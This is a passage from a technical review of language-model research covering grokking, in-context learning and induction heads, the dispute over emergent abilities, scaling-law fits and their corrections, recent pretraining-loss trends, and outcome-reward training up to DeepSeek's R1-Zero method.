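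These explanations are mostly compatible. Each describes a case where memorizing is fast and something delays the general solution. Grokking may not require a neural network, since Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, also found it in linear regression. They could induce it on arithmetic tasks by adding irrelevant dimensions to the data.

### Evidence from language models

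Grokking should be rare in the pretraining of large language models. The network that learned division trained on each problem roughly 100,000 times, while a language model trains on most of its text about once, so it has little opportunity to memorize first and generalize later.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, report a version of grokking in OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They compared ten saved versions from different points in pretraining and counted a text as memorized once the model's loss on it became low and stable. Performance on related benchmark questions improved later, and the lag was longer for harder material. But different groups of texts went through this sequence at different times. Li and colleagues say that grokking in its original form, with most of the data memorized together and a single leap in test performance, cannot be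 found in pretraining.

Even this limited result is open to doubt. The researchers focused on questions that the model eventually answered correctly every time, so improvement was guaranteed and only its timing is informative. They also acknowledge that a model's loss on a text can become low before the model has seen it, which is not memorization in the usual sense. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) object that the saved versions of the model received extra training before each test, so pretraining alone may not have caused the pattern.

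Muckatira and colleagues trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters and tested whether they preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. They separated the test items by whether the key phrase, such as "this sketch" or "this sketches", had appeared word for word in the training text. Their main model reached 80% accuracy on items with familiar phrases 100 to 900 steps before it did on the others. Randomly dividing the same items did not reproduce the lag. However, other sentences in the training text may have followed the same grammatical rule, and it is not very surprising that the models did better on familiar phrases first. The researchers also kept only five of 67 sets of test items, excluding those that the models learned too early or never learned, among others. The study is good evidence that such lags can occur, but it gives little indication of how often they do.

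Other evidence points against grokking in practical training. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reported that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had failed. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found that, on tasks that require combining facts, a model trained only until its training accuracy levels off can do just as well as one trained longer, given enough suitable data.

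A broader claim about grokking has also been challenged. Communications of the ACM reported findings by Ahmed Imtiaz Humayun and colleagues that image classifiers, and a language model tested on Shakespeare, grok when judged on adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes designed to cause mistakes. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (Van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog, 2026) reproduced the late improvement in image classifiers but found that the test had been too easy, because rounding errors and a side effect of the training algorithm had disrupted the method for finding harmful changes. Under stronger methods, networks trained on CIFAR-10 showed almost none of the apparent robustness, although some small networks trained on handwritten digits kept a little.

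### What small experiments can establish

Small experiments are well suited to finding causes because they take little compute to repeat. In modular arithmetic, researchers can check every possible problem. They can also change one setting and see whether the delay disappears, as Kumar and colleagues did with the output multiplier. Some findings also apply beyond these experiments. For example, the rounding error in the softmax affects standard software for training networks of any size, although *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) argues that weight decay usually keeps the scores small enough to avoid the resulting spikes in the loss.

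These experiments cannot show how common grokking is, because researchers choose tasks, amounts of data and training lengths that produce it. For their best-known run, Power and colleagues extended training tenfold and turned off weight decay to emphasize how late generalization can begin. To estimate how often grokking happens in practice, researchers would have to select ordinary training runs without knowing their outcomes and continue them far beyond the usual stopping point. This is feasible for networks that do arithmetic but too expensive for large language models.

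## In-context learning and abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

Grokking is hard to find outside small experiments, but large language models use in-context learning all the time. They do new tasks from examples in the prompt, with no change to their parameters. Suppose someone gives a model this text to continue:

bread = pain, milk = lait, apple =

A capable model continues with "pomme". The prompt does not mention French or translation, so the model has to infer the task from two examples. Researchers call a prompt with a few examples few-shot and one with none zero-shot. The older method, fine-tuning, adjusts the model's parameters using thousands of examples of the task.

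### GPT-2 and GPT-3

In 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained only to predict the next word on web pages. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) prompted it with pairs of English and French sentences, followed by a new sentence to translate. On BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations from 0 to 100, it scored 5 from English to French and 11.5 from French to English. The best system that learned without translated pairs scored 33.5 from French to English. Radford and colleagues still called the result "surprising to us", because they had removed non-English pages from the training data and found only about 10 megabytes of French in what remained.

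Brown, Mann and colleagues then trained eight models for *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The largest, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the five largest models. In the symbol task, the model must recover a word whose letters have been separated by random punctuation or spaces.

| Parameters (billions) | Trivia questions (64 examples) | Two-digit addition (50 examples) | Removing symbols (100 examples) |
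|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 32.1 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| 2.7 | 42.3 | 8.9 | 6.6 |
| 6.7 | 51.6 | 11.9 | 11.0 |
| 13 | 57.5 | 55.5 | 27.3 |
| 175 | 71.2 | 100 | 67.2 |

Suppose a forecaster had seen only the first three rows and assumed that each doubling in size would add as many points as it had between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters. For the 13-billion-parameter model, they would have predicted 58% on trivia, which is almost exactly right, and 14% on addition, which is 41 points too low.

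It is unclear how much the models learned from the prompts. GPT-3 scored 8% on the symbol task with no examples and 67% with 100, and such puzzles are probably rare on the web, so it seems to have learned that task on the spot. But it must have learned French during pretraining, so the examples in a translation prompt can only indicate what to do. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 three-digit additions from their test and found only 17, so GPT-3 had not simply memorized the answers. They left open how much GPT-3 learns most tasks from the prompt and how much it recognizes them from training. Some tasks were too hard for every model, including GPT-3, which could almost never reverse the letters of a word even with 100 examples.

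### What researchers had anticipated

Researchers had known for decades that a network with fixed weights can learn. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) describes a method that Hochreiter and colleagues published in 2001. At each step, the network receives a number *x* and the correct *y* from the previous step, and has to predict the *y* that matches the new *x*. It trains on many related tasks. In one experiment, described in *Learning to Learn Neural Networks* (2016), the tasks were quadratic functions with different coefficients. After training, the network's predictions for a new function improve as it sees more examples, even with its weights fixed. Brown and colleagues note that their approach resembles this one.

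But Hochreiter and colleagues designed the training so that the network had to learn from recent examples, and it was much less clear that ordinary text would have the same effect. Radford and colleagues speculated that it would, because web pages contain natural demonstrations of tasks, such as a French quotation followed by its translation, and a model that can do the task will predict such pages better. They published this idea together with the results, so it is weak evidence of what they believed beforehand. The best record of an advance prediction is OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which hypothesized, over a year before GPT-3, that performance on these tasks would increase further with more computing power and data.

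That was correct, but it did not specify which tasks would improve, by how much or at what size. Other researchers wrote down even less about what they expected. Most of them fine-tuned their models, which gave better results at the time, so their choice is only weak evidence that they did not expect prompting to work. A year after GPT-3, Xie, Liang and colleagues still described in-context learning as a "surprising ability" in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021).

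### Induction heads

A Transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention heads are components that pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argue that pairs of these heads may account for most in-context learning. Suppose a text mentions "Mrs Okafor" and later reaches "Mrs" again, and treat each word as one token. The pair works as follows:

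1. A head in an early layer copies information about each token to the token after it. "Okafor" now carries the information that "Mrs" came just before.
2. At the second "Mrs", a head in a later layer, called the induction head, searches for a token that carries this information and finds "Okafor".
3. The induction head raises the probability that "Okafor" comes next.

This works for any two tokens, including ones the model never saw together in training. It can also cause mistakes. When a passage from *Harry Potter* mentioned "Mrs Potter" after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", models with induction heads predicted "Potter" less well than they had before the heads formed. Olsson and colleagues found that the same heads also seem to handle more abstract patterns, in which the tokens are similar but not identical.

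To measure in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues compared a model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. The difference was below 0.15 early in training, rose to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period. The change was abrupt, and its size was about the same in models of very different sizes. Olsson and colleagues point out that one would naively expect gradual improvement and better results in larger models.

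To test whether induction heads cause in-context learning or merely appear at the same time, the researchers also altered the models. An induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer, so one-layer Transformers cannot form one, and they showed little in-context learning. A small design change gave each token direct access to information about the previous token, which made the earlier head unnecessary. One-layer models then learned in context, and deeper models did so earlier in training. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

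The evidence for large models was only correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the results of removing induction heads from somewhat larger models. Without these heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted the next token in artificial sequences no better than chance. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse than before but still better than chance, so it may have had another way to do the task.

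Researchers have also begun to predict when induction heads form. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) shows that in a simplified Transformer, the time they take to form grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length makes them take about four times as long.

### The role of training data

Xie and colleagues tested what kind of text produces in-context learning. They created artificial documents, each with a hidden theme that a model had to infer from the earlier text to predict the rest. The examples in a prompt also share a hidden task, which a model can infer in the same way. Small Transformers trained on these documents learned in context, and so did LSTMs, an older kind of network.

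*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan et al., 2022) found that in-context learning is helped by training data with many rare items that appear in clusters, as a person's name does in a news story. A model gains little by memorizing rare items, but it can use information about them from earlier in the text. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh et al., 2023) found that the ability can fade if training continues, as the network comes to rely on information stored in its weights. This is almost the reverse of grokking, since anyone who tested only the final network would conclude that it had never learned in context.

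### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that, for few-shot tasks, this means scores stay at chance level up to a certain scale and then rise well above chance. If many abilities emerge this way, tests on small models give little warning of what larger ones will do. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, treats this unpredictability as central.

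Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that the jumps may come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, a model gets each one right with probability 0.90, and the errors are independent. The whole answer is right with probability

0.90¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

Suppose a model must get ten tokens right to answer a question, with the same independent chance of getting each one right. If that chance is 0.50, its chance of getting the whole answer right is only about 0.001, so it would probably get every question wrong on a 100-question test. At 0.99 per token, its chance of getting the whole answer right is about 0.90. Steady progress per token therefore looks like a long period of failure followed by a sudden rise. Scores can jump even when the answer is a single token, because the model's top choice is either right or wrong. If the right answer's probability rises from 0.30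 to 0.40 while a wrong answer stays at 0.35, the score goes from 0 to 1. Schaeffer and colleagues found that apparent jumps became smooth curves under measures that give credit for partial progress.

One objection is that users usually need the whole answer to be right, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Forecasts of per-token accuracy are also of limited use because small errors compound over a whole answer. If the forecast is 0.97 and could be off by 0.02 either way, the exact-match score on a ten-token answer could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.90.

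The scoring explanation also accounts for little of the jump in GPT-3's addition results. Converting the scores to accuracy per digit, extending the trend from the models with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, and converting back gives a forecast of about 14% for the 13-billion-parameter model, whether one assumes two-digit or three-digit answers. That model actually scored 55.5%. The probabilities that the models assigned to the right answers might have shown more progress, but no one could have predicted the jump from the published scores alone.

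Du and colleagues (2024) objected on different grounds. They compared models by pretraining loss instead of size and found that some abilities appear only once the loss falls below a tipping point. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they concluded that the tipping point remains even with continuous measures. If it is the same for different models, researchers who can forecast a model's loss can also forecast whether it will have the ability, but only after they have located the tipping point using an earlier model. Induction heads also form abruptly, and scoring can't explain this because the change shows up in the loss itself. However, they form during the training of a single model, whereas Wei and colleagues' claim concerns differences between models.

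### Tasks that get worse before they improve

Scores on some tasks fall as models grow. McKenzie and colleagues (2023) collected examples in *Inverse Scaling*, and Wei and others (2023) reported U-shaped scaling, in which performance falls and then recovers in still larger models. This might happen, for example, when a user asks for a well-known proverb with a different last word. A small model that hasn't learned the proverb would have no strong preference for the usual ending. A medium-sized model that has learned it would recite it unchanged, while a large model that has also learned it would follow the instruction. Someone who had tested only the small and medium-sized models would expect the large one to do even worse.

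GPT-3's results include a possible U-shaped curve, with scores falling and then rising as the model gets larger. On a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, few-shot scores fell from 60.6% at 0.35 billion parameters to 49.0% at 1.3 billion, then reached 75.0% at 13 billion. But the test has only 104 questions, so the fall amounts to 12 answers and could easily be chance. Anyone who searches dozens of tasks for U-shaped curves will find some that are due to chance.

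### Forecasting scores from smaller models

A model's loss falls smoothly with scale, so researchers often try to forecast the loss first and then convert it into a task score. A common formula is

score = *a* · e^(*cx*) + *b*

where *x* measures prediction error on held-out text, and researchers fit *a*, *b* and *c* to the results of smaller models. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues and found that only 18 of them, or 39%, improved in this smooth, predictable way. On the other 28, scores fell, changed direction, varied too much, showed no trend or rose suddenly.

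Changes in the experiment could also change the pattern. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two datasets, RedPajama and C4. On one reading test, the RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner when prediction error was measured on C4 text, but the order reversed when it was measured on computer code. They also compared ten tasks that two research groups had used, and the trends clearly differed on three. For example, scores on a test of common sense followed a clean curve in one group's results but rose and fell in the other's.

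Lourie and colleagues' 39% figure is based on how well a curve fits finished results. It does not mean that 61% of forecasts would fail badly, because a forecast can be roughly right even if the scores are noisy. Some tasks may also lack a trend only because the models are too similar. A set of yes-or-no questions showed no trend in one group's results because the models covered a narrow range of losses, but a trend appeared across the other group's wider range.

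Forecasts seem to work better under restricted conditions. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) calls the overall record mixed, but highlights a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss corresponds closely to ability as long as the pretraining data stay the same, even if the model's size or design changes. That finding is compatible with the reversals Lourie and colleagues found, which came from comparing different datasets. It fits less well with Xie and colleagues' result that, on artificial documents, larger models learned better in context even when their pretraining loss was the same.

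How predictable a model's performance is also depends on what is being forecast. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) compared models with 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters and found that accuracy on individual tasks varied considerably between saved versions of the same model, especially for small models. Measures based on the probability of the correct text generally gave smoother trends, and earlier studies had found that averages over several tasks are easier to predict than many individual scores. A developer could therefore forecast a model's overall performance fairly well without knowing whether it will be able to do a particular task.

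### What finished models can show

Most of the evidence on emergent abilities comes from models that had already been trained. Researchers who know the results can search for the tasks with the sharpest jumps, or for a measure that makes a jump disappear, and with enough tasks and measures they will probably find both. Lourie and colleagues reduced this problem by using every task in a set that other people had chosen, but they too fitted curves to known results. Studies like these can show that an ability depends on induction heads or that a score hid gradual progress, but not how surprised anyone should have been, because a curve that looks smooth afterwards may have had several plausible continuations beforehand.

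To find out, forecasters would have to commit to a specific range in advance. For example, a forecast that a 13-billion-parameter model would score between 10% and 25% on two-digit addition would have been clearly wrong.

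## How predictably performance improved with scale

Loss is the easiest property of a large model to predict. Task scores can jump, but loss has usually fallen along a smooth curve as researchers added parameters, data or computing power. Researchers fit a formula, called a scaling law, to this curve using small models, then use it to predict the loss of larger ones.

### The first measurements

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) at the Chinese company Baidu took some of the first broad measurements, in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*. They trained networks for translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition on training sets of many sizes. In every field, error on new data followed a power law:

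error = *c* / *m*^*k* + *e*

Here *m* is the number of training examples, *e* is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and *c* and *k* are constants fitted to the results. Each doubling of the data multiplies the error above *e* by the same factor, so plotting that excess error against *m* gives a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

Hestness and colleagues measured slopes (*k*) from 0.07 to 0.35, whereas theory had generally implied 0.5 or 1. With a *k* of 0.5, halving the removable error takes four times as much data, but with a *k* of 0.07 it takes about 20,000 times as much. Better network designs moved the line down without making it steeper.

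In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found similar regularities for Transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5% and doubling the data lowered it by about 6%, as long as nothing else limited performance. Some of these trends continued across more than seven orders of magnitude. The network's shape, such as whether it was deep or wide, made little difference.

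Kaplan and colleagues also worked out that their trends had to fail eventually. If the trend for computing power continued, loss would drop below the lowest value that their trend for data allowed. The two curves crossed at around a trillion parameters, so at least one trend had to fail by then.

### How large a model to train

Training a language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text, so a developer with a fixed amount of computing power can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in computing power to make the model larger. For a tenfold increase, they recommended making it 5.5 times as large and training it on 1.8 times as many tokens.

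Developers accordingly built larger models without adding training data. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters, 1.6 times as many as GPT-3, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens. Nobody recorded a probability that this was the right balance between model size and data, but companies probably would not have paid for these training runs if they had thought the models were several times too large.

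*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) found that, as computing power increases, model size and training data should grow at about the same rate. The finding was based on training over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. A rule published in 2020 had favored increasing model size much more than data. For 1,000 times the computing power, that rule gives a model 155 times as large and 6.5 times as many training tokens, whereas equal growth multiplies each by about 32.

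Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best balance in three ways. The third was to fit a formula for the loss:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. *A*/*N*^*a* is the extra loss from a finite model, and *B*/*D*^*b* is the extra loss from finite data. The published constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28.

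The table applies them to Gopher and to Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained with about as much computing power as Gopher to test the new advice.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Remaining loss (*E*) | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Loss from finite size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Loss from finite data | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

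The new rule predicts that Chinchilla's smaller size, a quarter of Gopher's, raises its loss by 0.03, while its extra training text lowers it by 0.09. When trained, Chinchilla beat Gopher on most tasks, and by more than seven percentage points on a test covering 57 subjects. This is strong evidence for the rule, because the researchers chose Chinchilla's size using much smaller models, and the prediction could have failed.

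### Errors in both fits

Two groups had fitted smooth curves to similar models and come to opposite advice. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the 2020 study had mishandled the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, which developers usually reduce during training. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* and found that careful reduction of the learning rate was not essential. They reproduced the 2020 result and traced it to three other causes:

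1. Kaplan and colleagues had not counted the computing done by the last layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary. That layer takes up a large share of the work in a small model.
2. Training began with a warmup, a period of deliberately small adjustments, that was too long for small models.
3. The settings of the training algorithm did not change with the size of the model, although the best settings do.

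After Porian and colleagues corrected all three problems, their results agreed closely with Hoffmann and colleagues' rule. The problems were worst in the smallest models, which changed the slope of the fitted line, so the error in the recommended model size grew as developers extended the line to larger compute budgets.

The Chinchilla formula also had a mistake. For Gopher's compute budget, Hoffmann and colleagues' first two methods gave optimal model sizes of 67 and 63 billion parameters, while the formula gave 40 billion. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered the data points from a published chart, refitted the formula, and found that the original constants fitted the points badly. The stated margins of error were also implausibly small, since margins that narrow would have required over 600,000 training runs and Hoffmann and colleagues had probably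 done fewer than 500. The original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best fit.

The new constants are *E* = 1.82, *A* = 482, *B* = 2,085, *a* = 0.348 and *b* = 0.366. They imply that the best model size for Gopher's compute budget is about 72 billion parameters, in line with the other two methods. They also change the predicted losses to 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, which halves the gap between them. With the old constants, an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would only have matched Chinchilla's loss of 1.94, but with the new ones it would reach 1.95 and beat Chinchilla's 1.97.

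Although the gap is only 0.03, according to the corrected formula a well-balanced model could have matched Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's computing power. The small gap also helps explain why the 2020 law would have predicted the next large model's loss fairly well, even though using it to decide which model to train would have wasted a lot of money. Loss changes little near the best balance, so a small measurement error can greatly change the recommended model size.

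### A forecast of GPT-4's loss

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on a set of its own code that was not in the training data. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the training run began, without using any results from that run. It fitted a power law in compute, plus a constant, to smaller models trained in the same way, each using at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The prediction was very accurate.

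The developers also forecast how well GPT-4 would write short programs, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. They sorted most of the problems into groups by difficulty and registered their predictions before training ended. The predictions were close for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

However, OpenAI published the loss forecast only after it had succeeded, and outsiders don't know how many similar forecasts failed. The report also gives no probability or range for the forecast.

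### The acceleration in 2026

OpenAI released a much longer record on November 22, 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026). It includes measurements for models going back to GPT-3.5, again on OpenAI's own code. Pachocki proposed that AI developers use pretraining loss to compare models and to set shared safety limits.

The measure is log-perplexity, the usual loss of a language model. It is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). GPT-4o scored 0.904 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.761, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology publication 机器之心. The geometric mean of the probability given to the correct token therefore rose from about 40% to 47%.

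Most of the improvement was recent. Researchers at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, fitted two connected straight lines to the released models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The multiple depends on how the trend is fitted, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten, which is a large change even at the low end. A forecaster who extended the earlier line by nine months would have predicted a drop of 0.017, but the later line fell by about 0.12 over the same length of time.

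A standard scaling law suggests that if computing power grows by the same factor each year, loss should fall by less and less. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, each tenfold increase in computing power removes about a third of the removable loss, if model size and training data stay in balance. Starting from Chinchilla's computing power, the first tenfold increase would lower the loss by about 0.05 and the next by about 0.035.

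The law could still hold, because it relates loss to computing power, while OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates. Raschka would like to see the same chart with computing power on the horizontal axis. If a company barely increases its pretraining for two years and then catches up, loss will drop suddenly even if the law holds exactly. If the exponents from the corrected formula apply to OpenAI's code, going from a loss of 0.904 to 0.761 would take about 12 times as much computing power with an unavoidable loss of 0.5, and about 35 times as much with an unavoidable loss of 0.6. Outsiders don't know the computing power or the unavoidable loss, so they can't tell whether the models are on the old curve or below it.

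Some evidence points to a catch-up. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and began to improve with GPT-5.3. In a forum comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. gw cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but thinks any other explanation should have to be better than this one. It seems the most plausible account so far, since it explains both why the loss stayed flat and when it began to fall.

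Part of the bend could also come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens were longer, each would be harder to predict, and a better model could show the same loss per token. Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this, and the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the chart's shape is an artifact. OpenAI acknowledges that the set of code is small. But these problems would more easily explain the flat stretch than the steep fall after it.

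Anthropic's losses show a milder change than OpenAI's. They appear in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on December 4. Jared Kaplan led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. According to figures from 机器之心, the loss fell by 0.034 in the 23 months between Claude 1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by 0.025 in the seven months from April to November 2026, counting an unreleased model. The later rate is about 2.4 times the earlier one. Anthropic used different test data, so its losses can't be compared directly with OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR also found Anthropic's acceleration less clear, and thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

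### New methods and old curves

The constants in a scaling law apply only to one way of training on one kind of data. OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast stayed within these limits because the small models used the same methods as GPT-4. Better methods can shift the whole curve, as Hestness and colleagues saw with improved network designs, and researchers can't predict from results with the old methods when this will happen or how large the shift will be.

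*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) adds progress over time to the Chinchilla formula by letting each parameter and each token count for more every year. When fitted to language models from 2012 to 2023, the formula implies that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. This is useful for forecasts over many years, but it averages over past discoveries, so it can't predict whether a particular new method will work.

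Much of the progress may come from better data. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) paired published training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from each of those years, and compared the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes 3.7 times. But the largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about 1/59,000 of Chinchilla's total, so the proportions could be quite different for large models.

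At Anthropic, progress in methods has made computing power a poor guide to how good a model is. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, said most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, some far fewer. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, which can be used to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But even an exact forecast of loss would have missed one of the largest recent improvements. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had pretraining losses between 0.902 and 0.904, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Most of that gain came from reinforcement learning after pretraining.

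## Training by final answers alone and long chains of reasoning

OpenAI has published little about the reinforcement learning behind o1, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method in detail. DeepSeek's model wrote out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before giving an answer. Apart from a minor formatting requirement, the reward depended only on whether the final answer was right. Researchers call this an outcome reward. In the best-known comparison from 2023, process rewards, which are given for each step of the reasoning, had worked better.

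### Written reasoning before 2024

A Transformer does a fixed amount of computing for each token, so a model that writes out intermediate steps does more computing before it answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues put eight worked examples in the prompt of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. PaLM then set a record on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems, beating even a fine-tuned GPT-3 that used a second model to check its solutions.

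Zelikman and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, turned prompting into a training method. A model writes out solutions to problems, and the researchers keep those that end in the right answer. Where the model fails, they show it the right answer and ask for reasoning that leads there. They then fine-tune the model on the results and repeat the cycle. Nobody checks the steps, so this was already a form of training by final answers. The method failed with GPT-2, which was too weak to start the cycle even in arithmetic. On yes-or-no questions, a model is often right by luck, so many bad explanations end up in the training data.

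### Feedback on answers and feedback on steps

The case for process rewards is that a wrong final answer doesn't show which step failed, and a right one can follow from bad reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K. One model learned only from final answers, using a version of STaR, and another learned to imitate solutions written by people. Each produced 96 solutions per problem. The researchers chose among these either by majority vote or with a reward model, a network that estimates whether a solution is correct. The table gives percentages.

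| Training and choice of solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers, majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human solutions, majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Final answers, reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Human solutions, reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |

Feedback on reasoning steps barely changed how often the models reached the right answer, but it made their reasoning much sounder. The figures for flawed reasoning are rough because the people who judged the steps often disagreed.

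In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more feedback. People labeled 800,000 individual steps. GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and a reward model picked one. The reward model trained on steps picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the one trained on final answers and 69.6% for a majority vote. The two reward models were trained on different data, but feedback on steps also did better in smaller experiments where the data were the same.

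Lightman and colleagues' result was good evidence about how to choose among finished solutions, but not about how to train the model that writes them, because they deliberately did not train that model with reinforcement learning. The result therefore did not show that outcome rewards would fail in training. Uesato and colleagues had found evidence that they could work, since final-answer training cut their model's errors from 41.5% to 23.5%.

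### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI announced o1 on September 12, 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the model ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and scored high enough on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the US math olympiad, to place among the country's top 500 students. OpenAI attributed these results to large-scale reinforcement learning that taught the model to use its chain of thought productively, but did not publish the algorithm. It published two charts that, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, showed accuracy on AIME problems rising roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the computing power used for training, and at least as much with the computing power used for answering.

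Outsiders had to guess the rest. On the day of the release, Jason Rute said in the forum thread *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"* (2024) that the approach resembled what works in formal theorem proving, where programs search for proofs and improve by reinforcement learning. Process rewards were another reasonable guess, because Hunter Lightman had worked on o1, according to Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. DeepSeek tried both ideas and dropped them.

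### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. The team skipped the usual stage of imitating human solutions and went straight to reinforcement learning. Each training step had four parts:

1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions.
2. A program scored each answer, giving 1 if it matched the known solution or passed the tests and 0 if not. (A second reward, for putting the reasoning between the right markers, is left out here.)
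3. The program compared each answer with the others to the same question by computing its advantage:

   advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

4. An update to the parameters made answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

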